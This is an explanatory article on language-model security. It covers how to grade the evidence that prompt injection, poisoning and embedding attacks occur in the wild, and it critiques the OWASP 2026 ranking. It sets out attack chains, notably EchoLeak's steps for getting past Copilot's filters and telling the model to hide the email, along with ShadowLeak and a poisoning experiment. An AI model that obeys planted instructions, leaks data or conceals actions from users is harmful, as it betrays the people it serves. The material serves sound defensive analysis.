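# Language-model vulnerabilities without known attacks: how soon they may be exploited and how security teams prepare

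## What makes a language-model vulnerability theoretical

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Companies build these models into search assistants, customer-service chatbots, email programs and coding tools. These products can fail in ways that older software does not. For example, a sentence hidden in a web page can change what an assistant does for a user who only asked for a summary of that page. Security organisations publish lists of such weaknesses. Some of the listed attacks have occurred in real incidents. Researchers have described others, sometimes in great detail, but nobody has recorded a hostile use of them.

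Security teams defending this software have to judge how soon a documented attack might be used for the first time and what to do before then. A team that treats every published attack as urgent will spend money preparing for some that never happen, but if it waits until an attack has been used, it may be the first victim.

### How a language-model application reads text

The user's question is usually a small part of what the model receives. *Explaining prompt injection* (Rijo, 2026) lists the rest: the developer's standing instructions (the "system prompt"), the conversation so far, descriptions of the tools the model may call, the results of earlier calls, and any web pages, emails or documents the application has fetched. Many applications fetch documents through retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a document store for passages relevant to the question and adds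 them to the prompt. The model receives all of this as one sequence of tokens, the word fragments it processes.

Developers put tags around each part of the text a model reads to mark it as a system instruction, a user message or the output of a tool. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes the ranking these tags imply, in which system prompts outrank user messages and the model should treat tool output as information, never as commands. But the tags are tokens too, and only training teaches a model to respect them. To measure how well that works, Ye and colleagues built classifiers that estimate, from a model's internal activity, which role the model is assigning to a piece of text. In a conversation with correct tags, passages of the model's own reasoning scored 85% as reasoning. When the researchers labelled the whole conversation as user text,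 the same passages still scored 85% as reasoning and only 2% as user text, so the style of the writing had outweighed the label. This case study used a single open model, but the group found similar confusion in others. Across 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data, the attack succeeded 2% of the time where the measured confusion was lowest and 70% where it was highest.

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares prompt injection with SQL injection, in which a database runs text from a web form as if it were a command. Programmers can stop SQL injection with parameterised queries, which guarantee that the database never treats a visitor's input as an instruction. A language model only predicts the next token, so it has no distinction between instructions and input to enforce. David C thinks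 there is a good chance that nobody will ever fix prompt injection properly.

The harm a planted instruction can do depends on what the model can do. An agent is a language model that can call tools, such as email, a browser or a code shell, to carry out a task. The US standards agency NIST (2025) describes a loop in which software acts on the model's output and feeds the result back into the prompt, and the model then decides on the next step. Each pass can bring in text that a stranger wrote. A chatbot without tools gives a bad answer if it follows a planted instruction. According to David C, the worst case for an agent is that an attacker can do anything they could do with direct access to the same tools.

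### The main types of attack

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions instead of its developer's or user's. In direct injection, the attacker types the text into the application. OWASP (2023), the first list of language-model risks from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, gives the example of someone telling a support chatbot to forget its previous instructions and query private data stores. In indirect injection, the attacker plants the text in material that the model will read while working for someone else. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's screening tool to approve it for interview.

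According to Rijo, the security company Preamble privately reported the direct form to OpenAI in May 2022, and the programmer Simon Willison named it that September. *Not what you've signed up for*, by Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues, introduced the indirect form in February 2023.

Data and model poisoning happens before anyone uses the application. The attacker tampers with training data or with the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) so that the model later misbehaves. For example, an attacker might publish web pages that pair an odd phrase with gibberish, in the hope that a future model will train on them and produce gibberish whenever the phrase appears in its input. An attacker who poisons a model directly can simply offer it free to other developers, with the harmful behaviour hidden.

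To retrieve relevant passages, an application converts each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text, and stores the embeddings. OWASP's *LLM08:2025 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses* covers flaws in how applications generate, store or retrieve embeddings. An attacker could use these flaws to insert harmful content, manipulate the output or reach sensitive information. For example, a thief who copied a clinic's embeddings might be able to reconstruct patients' notes from them.

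In extraction, the attacker makes the model output text that its owner meant to keep private. The text may be the system prompt, as when a user asks a chatbot to repeat every sentence in the conversation and the reply includes the developer's instructions. NIST cites research in which a few fixed questions of this kind recovered more than 60% of prompts for some combinations of model and dataset. The text may also be training data, as when someone supplies the opening words of a memorised document and the model continues with a real person's email address or phone number.

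These types overlap in practice. An attacker may extract a system prompt to write a better injection, or hide an injection in an email solely to extract information.

### From weakness to harm

Security writing often uses "vulnerability", "exploit" and "attack" loosely, which makes it hard to tell whether something has happened yet. NIST's glossary lists more than a dozen definitions of "vulnerability", most of which describe a weakness that a threat source could exploit or trigger. The weakness exists whether or not anyone uses it. An exploit is a working method of using the weakness, and a proof of concept is an exploit that researchers build to show that an attack works.

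The recruiter's screening tool has a vulnerability from its first day because it passes CVs and instructions to the model together. Wording that reliably gets a CV approved is an exploit. If a consultant writes that wording and tries it on a test copy with invented applicants, it is a proof of concept. If a real applicant submits it to get a job, that is an attack, even if the tool ignores it. Harm follows only if the wrong person gets the interview, and a recruiter who reads every CV anyway may prevent that without noticing the hidden line.

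Only the real applicant's attempt happened "in the wild", meaning that a hostile party used the exploit against a system it does not own, outside research and authorised tests. The US cybersecurity agency CISA draws a similar line for its public catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited. The agency's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities* excludes scanning, security research and proofs of concept, but includes failed attacks, even on a honeypot (a decoy system set up to catch intruders), because the attacker meant them to succeed. CISA says that publishing a proof of concept can make exploitation more likely but does not show that anyone has exploited the vulnerability or will.

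CISA's rules for its catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities fit language models imperfectly. CISA defines exploitation as running malicious code without the system owner's permission, and a prompt injection written into a CV is not code in the usual sense. To be listed, a vulnerability must also have a clear remedy and a CVE record, the public entry for one disclosed software flaw. A flaw in a single product can meet both conditions, but prompt injection as a general weakness has no such remedy. Its absence from the catalogue would therefore be weak evidence that criminals don't use it.

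A CVE record alone is even weaker evidence of an attack. In June 2025 researchers disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw in the widely used Microsoft 365 Copilot that let a single crafted email make the assistant send out private data without the user clicking on anything. It has a CVE record and a severity score of 9.3. Rijo's article gives no evidence that anyone stole data this way, though it calls EchoLeak the first "industrial-scale casualty" of prompt injection.

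### Who writes the risk catalogues

Most practitioners encounter these attacks in risk catalogues, which are published lists of attack or failure types. The best known is probably the list from OWASP, a community of security practitioners. Jeff Williams, one of OWASP's founders, wrote its first top ten, for web applications, in 2001. Steve Wilson, now a co-chair of OWASP's generative-AI project, started the language-model version. In the O'Reilly book chapter *The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications*, Wilson recalls that in the spring of 2023 there was plenty of research on AI security in general but very little organised work on language models. He gathered the existing papers and blog posts, had ChatGPT draft a top ten in the format of the web list, and sent it to Williams without mentioning that ChatGPT had written most of it.

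Much more human work went into the published list. Nearly 500 experts joined the project, more than 125 of them as active contributors. They wrote up 43 threats and voted in several rounds until ten remained, according to OWASP. The list therefore reflected which threats the experts thought most important. OWASP (2026), the current edition, also draws on incident records.

NIST's taxonomy sorts attacks by the attacker's goals and what the attacker can control. MITRE ATLAS, from the non-profit MITRE Corporation, lists techniques for attacking AI systems and includes reports of actual cases. Lambros and Wilson (2026), in *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, mention two more catalogues: the AI Risk Repository, which merges 777 risks from 43 earlier taxonomies, and the AI Incident Database, which collects harms that have already occurred. An entry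 in the Incident Database is much stronger evidence that an attack has been used than a listing in the Repository, which shows only that somebody considered the attack worth including.

Wilson told the security company ReversingLabs that the risks on the 2023 list were purely theoretical when the project first drew it up. Wilson also admitted to wrongly thinking at first that careful developers could largely avoid prompt injection, as they could SQL injection.

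### What "theoretical" can mean

Taken literally, Wilson's remark about the risks is too strong. Six months before OWASP published the list in August 2023, Greshake and colleagues had shown indirect prompt injection working against Microsoft's Bing Chat, which the public was already using. When a user opened the chat sidebar in Microsoft's browser, instructions on the current web page could take effect even if the user could not see them. The 2023 list cites this work. Wilson presumably meant that nobody had yet recorded such attacks on real victims, which is a reasonable use of the word but only one of at least three.

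In the strictest sense, a theoretical attack is one that nobody has shown to work. The argument that it should be possible may be good, but nobody has tested it in an experiment.

In a looser sense, "theoretical" covers attacks that work only in a laboratory. The AI company Anthropic, with the UK's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models of between 600 million and 13 billion parameters on data that included a few poisoned documents. A hundred poisoned documents did not work reliably, but 250 made the models produce gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared. The number needed hardly changed with the size of the model, although for the largest one the poisoned documents made up only 0.00016% of the training tokens. This is good evidence that poisoning can require very few documents. It is weaker evidence about what an attacker could achieve, because the researchers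 controlled the training data and chose a harmless behaviour. A real attacker would have to get particular documents into a company's dataset, and the effect would have to survive the further training that companies apply before release. Anthropic left open whether so few documents would be enough for larger models or for worse behaviour, such as writing insecure code. As far as this experiment goes, those attacks are theoretical in the strictest sense.

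"Theoretical" can also describe an attack that works on a real product but that no criminal is known to have used. Bing Chat in early 2023 is the clearest example. Some cases are harder to separate from laboratory work. In *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, Elaasar and Lopes (2026) rebuilt short texts from embeddings made by commercial models. With OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, which companies can buy today, they recovered 47.4% of health-related instructions exactly, ignoring capital letters and spacing, and 24.5% of general ones. But the texts were test samples of 60 to 80 characters. An attacker would also have to steal the embeddings from someone's store first, and the researchers did not test that step.

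People who disagree about whether a risk is theoretical often mean different things by the word, and they may also define the attack more broadly or more narrowly. Both happen with poisoning, of which NIST lists several real cases. In 2016 Twitter users corrupted Microsoft's chatbot Tay in less than a day, at about the same time spammers sent millions of emails to mistrain Gmail's filter, and somebody fed altered ransomware samples to the VirusTotal service so that it would misclassify that family of malware. Someone thinking of these cases can rightly say that poisoning has been happening for a decade, while someone thinking of the documents used in a large language model's initial training can also rightly call it a laboratory result. The older systems kept learning from whatever users sent them, so an attacker could simply keep sending, whereas poisoning a language model's initial training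 requires getting text into a dataset that a company assembles in advance. Before grading the evidence more formally, it saves time to ask which attack is meant, on what kind of system, and who carried it out.

A vulnerability can be theoretical in any of these senses and still be exploited later. SecurityWeek quotes CISA as saying that, for ordinary software, a lack of evidence that anyone is exploiting a flaw now does not rule out future exploitation. With language models, records may not show an attack even if one has happened. Lambros and Wilson compared the OWASP ranking with thousands of public incident reports, but they could not estimate what share of true cases their method caught for poisoning or for vector and embedding weaknesses, so they left both where the experts' vote had put them.

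## Grading the evidence that an attack is real

People use "theoretical" in several senses, so a team's first step with any listed risk is to record its evidence level, which is how far anyone has shown the attack to work. The evidence level doesn't measure how much damage the attack could do or how likely it is next year, but people will struggle to agree on either while they disagree about what has already happened.

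### MITRE's three grades

MITRE ATLAS has a ready-made scale. MITRE builds the catalogue partly from observed attacks and partly from realistic demonstrations by red teams, the people authorised to attack a system in order to find its weaknesses. A reader needs to know which is which, so version 5.0.0 of the data added a field called "technique maturity". MITRE's *Updates* (2025), the project's changelog, dates it to September 2025 and defines three values:

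- **Feasible:** the technique has worked in a research or academic setting.
- **Demonstrated:** it has worked in a red-team exercise or a demonstration on a realistic AI system.
- **Realized:** a hostile party has used it in a real incident against an AI system.

*MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, May 2026) announced a filter for sorting the ATLAS matrix by this field, and a move to monthly releases.

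On MITRE's scale, the experiment with 250 poisoned documents would count as "feasible" and the attack on Bing Chat as "demonstrated". The scale doesn't cover attacks that nobody has shown to work, since even "feasible" requires a working result. A team that wants to track such attacks has to add its own lower level, which it might call "argued".

MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) grades 35 of the first 77 techniques and sub-techniques in its July 2026 release as realized, 30 as demonstrated and 12 as feasible. The feasible ones include membership inference (working out whether a particular record was in the training data) and cost harvesting (running up a victim's bill with expensive queries). The realized share, almost half, is a poor measure of how many AI attacks have happened, because it includes steps that attackers take in all sorts of campaigns, such as opening accounts and buying consumer hardware.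 The feasible group also includes reading a company's technical blog, which some attacker has surely done, so a low grade may only mean that MITRE has no case on file.

The grades also depend on how much an entry covers. "Manipulate AI Model" is graded realized, as is its sub-technique for hiding ordinary malware in a model file, but "Poison AI Model", the sub-technique for tampering with a model's weights, is only demonstrated. Someone who looked up only the heading could conclude that criminals are poisoning weights. "Training Data Poisoning" is also realized, but it covers older predictive systems as well as generative models and agents, so incidents like those involving Tay and Gmail's spam filter could justify the grade even if nobody had ever poisoned a large language model. MITRE attaches no date or incident to the grade, so a team should look for the case behind it before relying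 on it.

### Grades for ordinary software

Security teams already use three other schemes for flaws in ordinary software. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), maintained by the industry body FIRST, rates severity from 0 to 10. Version 4.0 includes exploit maturity as an input, and CERT/CC's *Exploit Maturity* explains how to assess it. A vulnerability is "unreported" if nobody knows of public exploit code, reported attempts or tools that would make attempts easier. It becomes "proof of concept" once exploit code is public. The top value is "attacked", which, according to VulnCheck's *Understanding Exploit Maturity*, covers failed attempts as well as successful ones. It also applies when somebody is selling an exploit kit for the vulnerability, so a vulnerability can be rated "attacked" before anyone has reported an attack.

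These tests, like CISA's definition of exploitation, treat an exploit as code. But a researcher who publishes a detailed description of a prompt injection has published most of the exploit. The CVSS specification, as quoted in Docs.rs' *cvss 2.2.0*, partly allows for this by noting that easy-to-use code or instructions add unskilled people to the pool of potential attackers.

CISA also uses a decision method called SSVC (Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization) to judge how urgently a flaw needs attention. Its exploitation value can be "none", "public proof of concept" or "active", and "active" requires reliable evidence that attackers are exploiting the flaw. CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue lists vulnerabilities without grading them. To be listed, a vulnerability must have a CVE record, a clear remedy and reliable evidence of exploitation.

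| Scheme | What it grades | Possible grades | Can it describe a weakness shared by all models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATLAS technique maturity | An attack technique | Feasible, demonstrated, realized | Yes |
| CVSS 4.0 exploit maturity | One vulnerability | Not defined, unreported, proof of concept, attacked | Not in practice |
| SSVC exploitation | One vulnerability | None, public proof of concept, active | Not in practice |
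| Known Exploited Vulnerabilities | One CVE record | Listed or not listed | No |

The last column matters because many language-model flaws are local cases of a general weakness. Willison (2025) described EchoLeak, the Copilot flaw, as an extended variant of an attack already seen in a dozen products. He expects the same problem wherever a system has access to private data, reads text from strangers and can send data out. Microsoft has fixed EchoLeak in Copilot, but a company running a different assistant can infer very little from that about its own exposure. The company can use the software schemes to grade the evidence for individual products, but for the general weakness it has to use ATLAS or its own scale.

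### Payload, obedience and harm

MITRE's definition of "realized" is too broad for prompt injection. It requires that a hostile party used the technique in an incident, but not that the technique worked. This is reasonable for ordinary software, because an attempt usually shows that someone has a working exploit and wants to use it. But anyone can hide a prompt injection in a web page with almost no effort, without testing it on any model. It therefore helps to split "realized" into three levels: somebody found a hostile payload, a model followed its instructions, and harm resulted.

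A team needs three things to claim the payload rung: the text or file, a record of where and when it appeared, and some reason to think its author was hostile. Hostile intent is often the hardest to show, because researchers plant instructions as tests and other people plant them as a joke or a protest. An instruction to send passwords to an unknown server is better evidence of hostile intent than one asking for a poem. A search of public web pages can provide enough evidence for this rung but not, on its own, for the other two.

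Showing that the model obeyed a payload's instruction requires records from inside the application of what the model read and the answer or tool call that followed. That action should match the instruction, and the user's request shouldn't explain it. If the team still has the original material, it can rerun the task several times with and without the payload and compare the results.

Usually only the operator has these records, and sometimes the victim's monitoring misses the attack. In the ShadowLeak attack, researchers hid instructions in an email that ChatGPT's Deep Research agent read through a connection to Gmail. The agent then sent data from the inbox to an outside address. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that the request came from the service's side, so the user's browser and their company's devices might have no trace of it.

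Showing harm requires evidence that the victim lost something, such as money leaving an account or private files in a stranger's hands. The evidence must also link the loss to what the model did, since a thief could have taken the same files with a stolen password. In the recruiting example, the payload is the hidden line in a real CV, obedience is the screening tool's undeserved approval, and harm is the wrong person getting the interview.

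Some attacks don't involve an instruction for the model to obey. These reach the middle rung if the technique had its intended effect. For poisoning, this would mean that the trained model shows the planted behaviour, and for stolen embeddings, that the thief recovered readable text from them.

### A worked example: EchoLeak

Researchers at Aim Labs, part of Aim Security, built a working proof of concept for EchoLeak in January 2025 and reported it privately to Microsoft. In *EchoLeak*, Reddy and Gujral (2025) reconstructed the attack from public material but did not reproduce it.

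The attacker sends an employee an email worded as an ordinary business request so that it gets past Microsoft's filter for injected prompts. When the employee later asks Copilot a question, Copilot retrieves the email along with internal documents. Instructions in the email make Copilot put the most sensitive details it can see into a web address in its answer. Copilot normally removes outside links, but its filter missed a style of link in which the address sits on a separate line. The attacker presents the link as an image, which the employee's program loads automatically, so the employee doesn't have to click anything.

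The last barrier was that the program blocked images from unapproved domains. Aim got around this with a Microsoft Teams preview service, which was on the approved list and could fetch outside addresses. The data then arrived in the attacker's server log. The email also contained an instruction for Copilot not to mention it, so the employee would have seen at most a broken image. "Zero-click" is a fair description, though the victim still had to ask Copilot something that brought up the email.

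The severity score of 9.3, which counts as critical, came from Microsoft. The US National Vulnerability Database rated the flaw 7.5, or high. The vulnerability database GCVE (2025) reproduces the CVE record, which contains the full scoring. Microsoft judged that the damage could spread beyond the vulnerable component and that an attacker could alter some information as well as read it. The National Vulnerability Database made neither judgment. The scores reflect different judgments of what an attack could do, and neither is evidence that one took place.

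Microsoft scored the vulnerability with the older CVSS 3.1 and marked the exploit as "unproven". Under the 3.1 formula, that mark and the existence of an official fix together reduce the score only from 9.3 to 8.1, so a vulnerability can keep a very high score with no known attack.

There is no known victim. Microsoft deployed a fix on its servers in May 2025 and published its advisory on 11 June. The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* (2025) reported no evidence of malicious use in the wild. CISA set the SSVC exploitation value to "none" three days after disclosure. Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users to the first-ever "zero-click" AI* attributes to Microsoft the stronger claim that bad actors did not access sensitive user data. Microsoft runs the service and is better placed than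 anyone to know, but it also has an obvious interest in the answer. "No known exploitation" is the safer wording because outsiders can't check how thoroughly Microsoft searched its logs for the months before the fix.

EchoLeak's grade is "demonstrated". The case for that grade is strong because the attack got past the defences of a real and widely used product. It doesn't meet any of the three higher grades because nobody has reported finding a hostile email of this kind, or a case where Copilot followed the instructions in one.

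Prompt injection as a whole has a higher grade, "realized", in insidejob's *LLM Prompt Injection*, a third-party copy of the ATLAS entry. Both grades are right, because one applies to a technique and the other to a particular chain of steps. A company assessing its own email assistant should grade something close to the event it fears, perhaps "an outsider's email makes our assistant send out internal files without a click". EchoLeak and ShadowLeak support a grade of "demonstrated" for that event. ShadowLeak had no known victims either, so it doesn't raise the grade, but it is evidence that the attack is more likely to work on a third product.

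### Common grading errors

People often mistake a severity score or a CVE record for a sign of attack. The default settings of CVSS encourage this. FIRST's *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023) explains that the base score is based on the worst case for threats until somebody enters better information. A vulnerability therefore gets the same score when nobody has looked for attacks as when attacks are under way.

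Another error is to mistake a vendor's or researcher's demonstration for an incident, which the wording of reports makes easy. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak "real-world" in their title and write that it was "weaponized". The product was real, but their own timeline notes that there was no exploitation in the wild. SecurityWeek's headline *‘EchoLeak’ AI Attack Enabled Theft of Sensitive Data via Microsoft 365 Copilot* could easily suggest that someone stole data, while the article explains only that attackers could have. Databases may then omit this qualification. Rankiteo's *Aim Security* (2025), an entry on a site that rates companies' security risk, describes EchoLeak as an "Attack with significant impact with customers data leaks". It also files the supposed attack under Aim Security, the company that discovered the flaw.

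A forecast of attacks can also be mistaken for evidence of them. GCVE's page on EchoLeak shows a score of 0.0717 for 16 November 2026 from EPSS, a system that estimates the chance that someone will try to exploit a vulnerability in the next 30 days. That score, about 7%, is higher than those of about 94% of scored vulnerabilities, but it is a statistical estimate. It is also a strange one, because Microsoft had fixed the flaw on its own servers eighteen months earlier.

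A value of "none" or "unreported" doesn't prove that nothing happened. CISA's value for EchoLeak dates from June 2025 and reflects what was known then. A team should record a date and a source for every grade it assigns, and note who could have seen an attack. For EchoLeak, that was mainly Microsoft. If a company builds its own assistant and doesn't keep records of what the model read and did, there may be nobody who could have seen one.

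## Checking expert rankings against incident records

Grading attacks one at a time is slow, so many teams start from an existing ranking, usually the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications. Expert opinion alone decided the order of the first two editions. For the third, released in August 2026, the project gave incident records a quarter of the weight. In announcing the list, OWASP (2026) quoted its founder, Steve Wilson, on testing expert opinion against "thousands of real-world incidents".

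The analysis behind the ranking doesn't support the conclusion that a high place on the list now means attacks are happening. Lambros and Wilson, who lead the project, published the analysis as an exploratory paper, not an official OWASP document. They report most of its weaknesses themselves, but they were checking their own list. Wilson also has a commercial interest in the subject as chief AI officer at the security company Exabeam, a role that Constantin (2026), in *The hardest AI security problems...*, asks readers to bear in mind.

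### What counts as an incident

Lambros and Wilson took 7,714 records from four public databases. CVE, GitHub's advisory database (GHSA) and OSV, which covers open-source packages, list software vulnerabilities. The fourth, AIAAIC, collects news reports of harm and controversy involving AI. Of the 7,714 records, 6,639 had enough detail to sort into categories. The vulnerability databases supplied 6,297 of those and AIAAIC only 342.

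About 95% of the "incidents" are therefore disclosures rather than attacks. EchoLeak would count as an incident under this definition even though it has no known victim. If criminals used one flaw to steal from a thousand companies, CVE would normally still have only one record for that flaw.

These databases also cover some flaws much better than others. A CVE record needs an identifiable product, and GHSA and OSV concentrate on open-source packages. A bug in a popular library for building chatbots will probably get an entry, but if a bank's in-house assistant follows instructions planted in an email, the bank may fix the problem without reporting it.

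People have misread vulnerability counts in this way for years. *SQLi Disclosures and the Last Five Years (Transparent Statistics)*, a 2015 blog post from the vulnerability database OSVDB, responded to a news article that had used CVE data to announce a surge in SQL injection. The post pointed out that CVE doesn't promise to cover every public disclosure. A count can rise because there are more flaws, because more people are looking for them, or because record-keeping has improved.

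Lambros and Wilson found their vulnerability records by searching for AI-related keywords, which also brought in software unrelated to language models. The models that sorted the records put 2,394 of them, more than a third, outside every category. At least 2,052 of these came from the vulnerability databases, since AIAAIC supplied only 342 records in total. Most of those were presumably ordinary bugs in products that mention AI, though the paper's examples of uncategorized records are social harms such as biased hiring tools and facial recognition that misidentifies people.

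Other collections have similar problems. *GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents*, a public dataset of 7,725 entries, combines real-world cases with research. One field shows whether each entry is "curated", "reviewed" or "auto", so users can leave out the poorly checked ones, but a carefully checked entry may still describe a laboratory result.

### Sorting the records

The project sorted its records into 20 candidate categories. Ten came from the 2025 list and six were new. The other four were narrower risks that the working group decided to fold into broader ones. It is safer to refer to all of them by name, because the paper keeps the 2025 numbers. "LLM03", for example, means supply-chain risk in the paper and excessive agency in the 2026 list. (Excessive agency means giving an application more tools, permissions or independence than it needs.)

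Three language models, Qwen 235B, Llama 405B and DeepSeek V3, independently assigned each record to one category or marked it as out of scope. Lambros and Wilson noted whether all three, two or none of the models agreed.

A single reviewer then checked 1,200 records by hand. For each one, the reviewer chose a label from the text alone, then looked at the models' votes and made a final decision. The reviewer's first label differed from the models' consensus 75% of the time, or in about 900 records, but the final decision overruled the consensus in only 553. In roughly 350 cases, the reviewer seems to have switched to the models' answer after seeing it. The reviewer may have corrected an oversight in these cases, or may have been swayed towards a mistake. A second reviewer could have helped to tell which, but there wasn't one.

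Lambros and Wilson attribute much of the disagreement to the categories, which overlap. A deepfake video of a politician could count as misinformation, as weaponised abuse of a model, or as a "cross-modal safety bypass", an attack through images, sound or video. Prompt injection often overlaps with "hidden context exposure", the new name for leaks of system prompts and similar material, because attackers may expose the hidden text to write a better injection.

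Lambros and Wilson also tried the same method on 46 incidents involving agents, which another OWASP group had collected and labelled. The method reproduced 26% of that group's labels. They call this modest corroboration, but agreement that low looks more like a warning.

### Correcting the counts

The labels contain so many errors that counting them directly would be misleading. Lambros and Wilson corrected the counts using precision, the share of records with a given label that belong in that category, and recall, the share of a category's true cases that received the label. Precision was 93% for both prompt injection and supply-chain risk, but 31% for hidden context exposure and 13% for vector and embedding weaknesses.

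The basic correction is simple:

estimated true cases = labels × precision ÷ recall

Suppose 100 records carry the label "vector and embedding weaknesses". At 13% precision, only 13 of them belong there. Lambros and Wilson couldn't estimate recall for this category, but as an illustration, those 13 records would imply 26 true cases in the corpus if recall were 50%, and 130 if it were 10%.

The paper confusingly says that categories with low precision get "large upward corrections", but low precision can only reduce an estimate. The corrected figure is higher than the original count only if recall is lower than precision, which is 13% in this example.

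The actual model goes beyond the formula by treating precision and recall as uncertain. It draws 16,000 plausible sets of values and ranks the categories in each, which gives every category a range of likely ranks. For sensitive information disclosure, in which an application reveals private data, the 90% range runs from about first to sixth. For several other categories, it covers more than ten places.

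Some of the model's inputs are assumptions. Nobody measured precision for the AIAAIC records, so the model started from an average of 50%. For 16 of the 20 categories, it also used an assumed recall of about 1% among these records. With those figures, the simple formula counts one AIAAIC label as about 50 true cases. The full model allows a wide range around both numbers, so it doesn't simply multiply each label by 50. Even so, a few hundred news stories could have a large and poorly measured influence on the ranking.

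Lambros and Wilson couldn't estimate recall for data and model poisoning, vector and embedding weaknesses, or unbounded consumption (making an application use so much computing power that it fails or runs up a huge bill). Nearly all the records for these categories came from one kind of source, either the vulnerability databases or AIAAIC, which left nothing to check them against. The project therefore ranked all three by the expert vote alone.

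The published list ranks poisoning fifth, unbounded consumption sixth and embedding weaknesses ninth, but these positions aren't evidence of how often incidents happen. They don't show that unbounded consumption attacks have increased since 2025, when that risk ranked tenth, or that criminals ignore embedding weaknesses. For these risks, including some of those most often called theoretical, the 2026 ranking is based on no more incident data than the earlier rankings were.

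### How far the experts and the records agree

To compare the two rankings, Lambros and Wilson used Cohen's kappa, which measures how much two sets of judgments agree beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa measures how much two raters agree beyond chance, from 0 for chance-level agreement to 1 for perfect agreement. If two people sort risks into "urgent" and "not urgent", and chance alone would make them agree half the time, agreeing on 60% of the risks gives a kappa of (0.60 − 0.50) ÷ (1 − 0.50), or 0.20. Lambros and Wilson used a weighted version, which penalises a large gap between two ranks more than a small one.

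Their result was also 0.20, with a 90% interval from −0.16 to 0.57. The interval includes zero, so the two rankings may agree no better than chance, but they may also agree moderately well. The interval is wide partly because the comparison covers only 17 categories and partly because the ranks are very uncertain.

Five categories had the largest disagreements. The ranges in brackets are 90% intervals.

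| Category | Rank from the expert vote | Rank from the records |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 1 (1–2) | 12 (4–18) |
| Persistent memory poisoning | 4 (2–7) | 16 (6–20) |
| MCP tool interface exploitation | 7 (5–9) | 16 (6–20) |
| Misinformation | 13 (9–16) | 2 (1–5) |
| Weaponised abuse of models | 17 (13–20) | 8 (3–15) |

Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports OWASP's statement that prompt injection would not make the top ten if risks were ranked only by raw incident numbers. The corrected estimate ranks it twelfth, but its range extends up to fourth. The records are therefore weak evidence that prompt injection is uncommon even among disclosures.

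Persistent memory poisoning means planting false information or instructions in the notes an agent keeps between sessions. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a standard way of connecting models to tools. Lambros and Wilson think both attacks have few records because they are new. They may be right, but a new attack would have few records at this stage whether criminals were about to adopt it or never would.

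Misinformation has the widest gap between expert ranking and incident records. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) quotes the published list's explanation that a confident wrong answer can now trigger a wrong action in connected software. This is a sensible concern about agents, but it doesn't match the records. Lambros and Wilson say that the corpus contains a large volume of deepfake and AI-generated disinformation incidents from AIAAIC. Such incidents aren't evidence that a coding assistant's mistakes will damage a company's systems.

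The count for weaponised abuse is even harder to explain. Lambros and Wilson attribute its 863 records to a broad definition that includes deepfakes and disinformation. But AIAAIC supplied only 342 records altogether, so at least 521 of the 863 must have come from vulnerability databases. Those databases don't normally cover deepfakes, so many of these records are probably mislabelled.

Lambros and Wilson still call the expert ranking "robust". Their evidence is a test of whether different labelling models would have changed the ranking drawn from the records. The existing classifier found an average of 86% of the true cases in each category, while the four models they compared it with found 69% to 74%. Its ranking was also close to the one from the hand-checked records, with a correlation of 0.918, where 1 would mean an identical order.

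Three of the four challengers are the same models that supposedly labelled the corpus, so it isn't clear how the test fits with the rest of the paper. The existing classifier never marks a record as out of scope, although about 38% of the hand-checked records belonged in no category. All four challengers date from 2024 or 2025, so newer models might do better. The test measures only how well software sorts the records, not whether the experts ranked the risks correctly or whether the databases contain a fair sample of what goes wrong.

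### Combining the vote and the records

The expert vote came from a survey in which about 29 people scored each risk for importance. ReversingLabs reports that the project's leaders described a list built on the judgment of hundreds of practitioners, and OWASP's announcement credits hundreds of experts with contributing. Both figures may be right, since people can write or review entries without answering the survey. Of the experts' contributions, though, only the survey answers went into the ranking. About 29 people therefore account for three-quarters of a typical risk's score, and for the whole score of poisoning, embedding weaknesses and unbounded consumption.

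According to ReversingLabs, the leaders kept most of the weight on the vote because they didn't want one noisy year of data to overrule it. Given the state of the data, that was reasonable. The exact split is still a judgment, and a rough calculation with the ranks in the table shows how much it matters:

- Prompt injection: 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 12 = 3.75
- Misinformation: 0.75 × 13 + 0.25 × 2 = 10.25

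A lower score means a higher place on the list. Misinformation would overtake prompt injection only if the vote's weight fell below about 45%. But a risk that came second in both rankings would score 2 and place above prompt injection even with the current weights.

Lambros and Wilson prefer a more complicated method that uses the size of the estimated incident rates as well as the ranks. It puts prompt injection narrowly ahead of sensitive information disclosure, but sensitive information disclosure came first when they combined only the ranks. They therefore treat the two as joint leaders, giving prompt injection a 99% chance of a place in the top three and sensitive information disclosure a 95% chance.

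Excessive agency, supply-chain risk, and data and model poisoning come next, but their ranges overlap too much to rank them firmly. Excessive agency is the only risk that clearly moved up, from sixth place in 2025 to third. Unbounded consumption reaches the top five in about a third of the model's draws. Four other risks do so in fewer than one draw in twenty: misinformation, hidden context exposure, embedding weaknesses, and improper output handling (passing a model's output to other software without checking it). Lambros and Wilson decline to rank these four against one another. The published list numbers them seventh to tenth anyway, so their order there means little.

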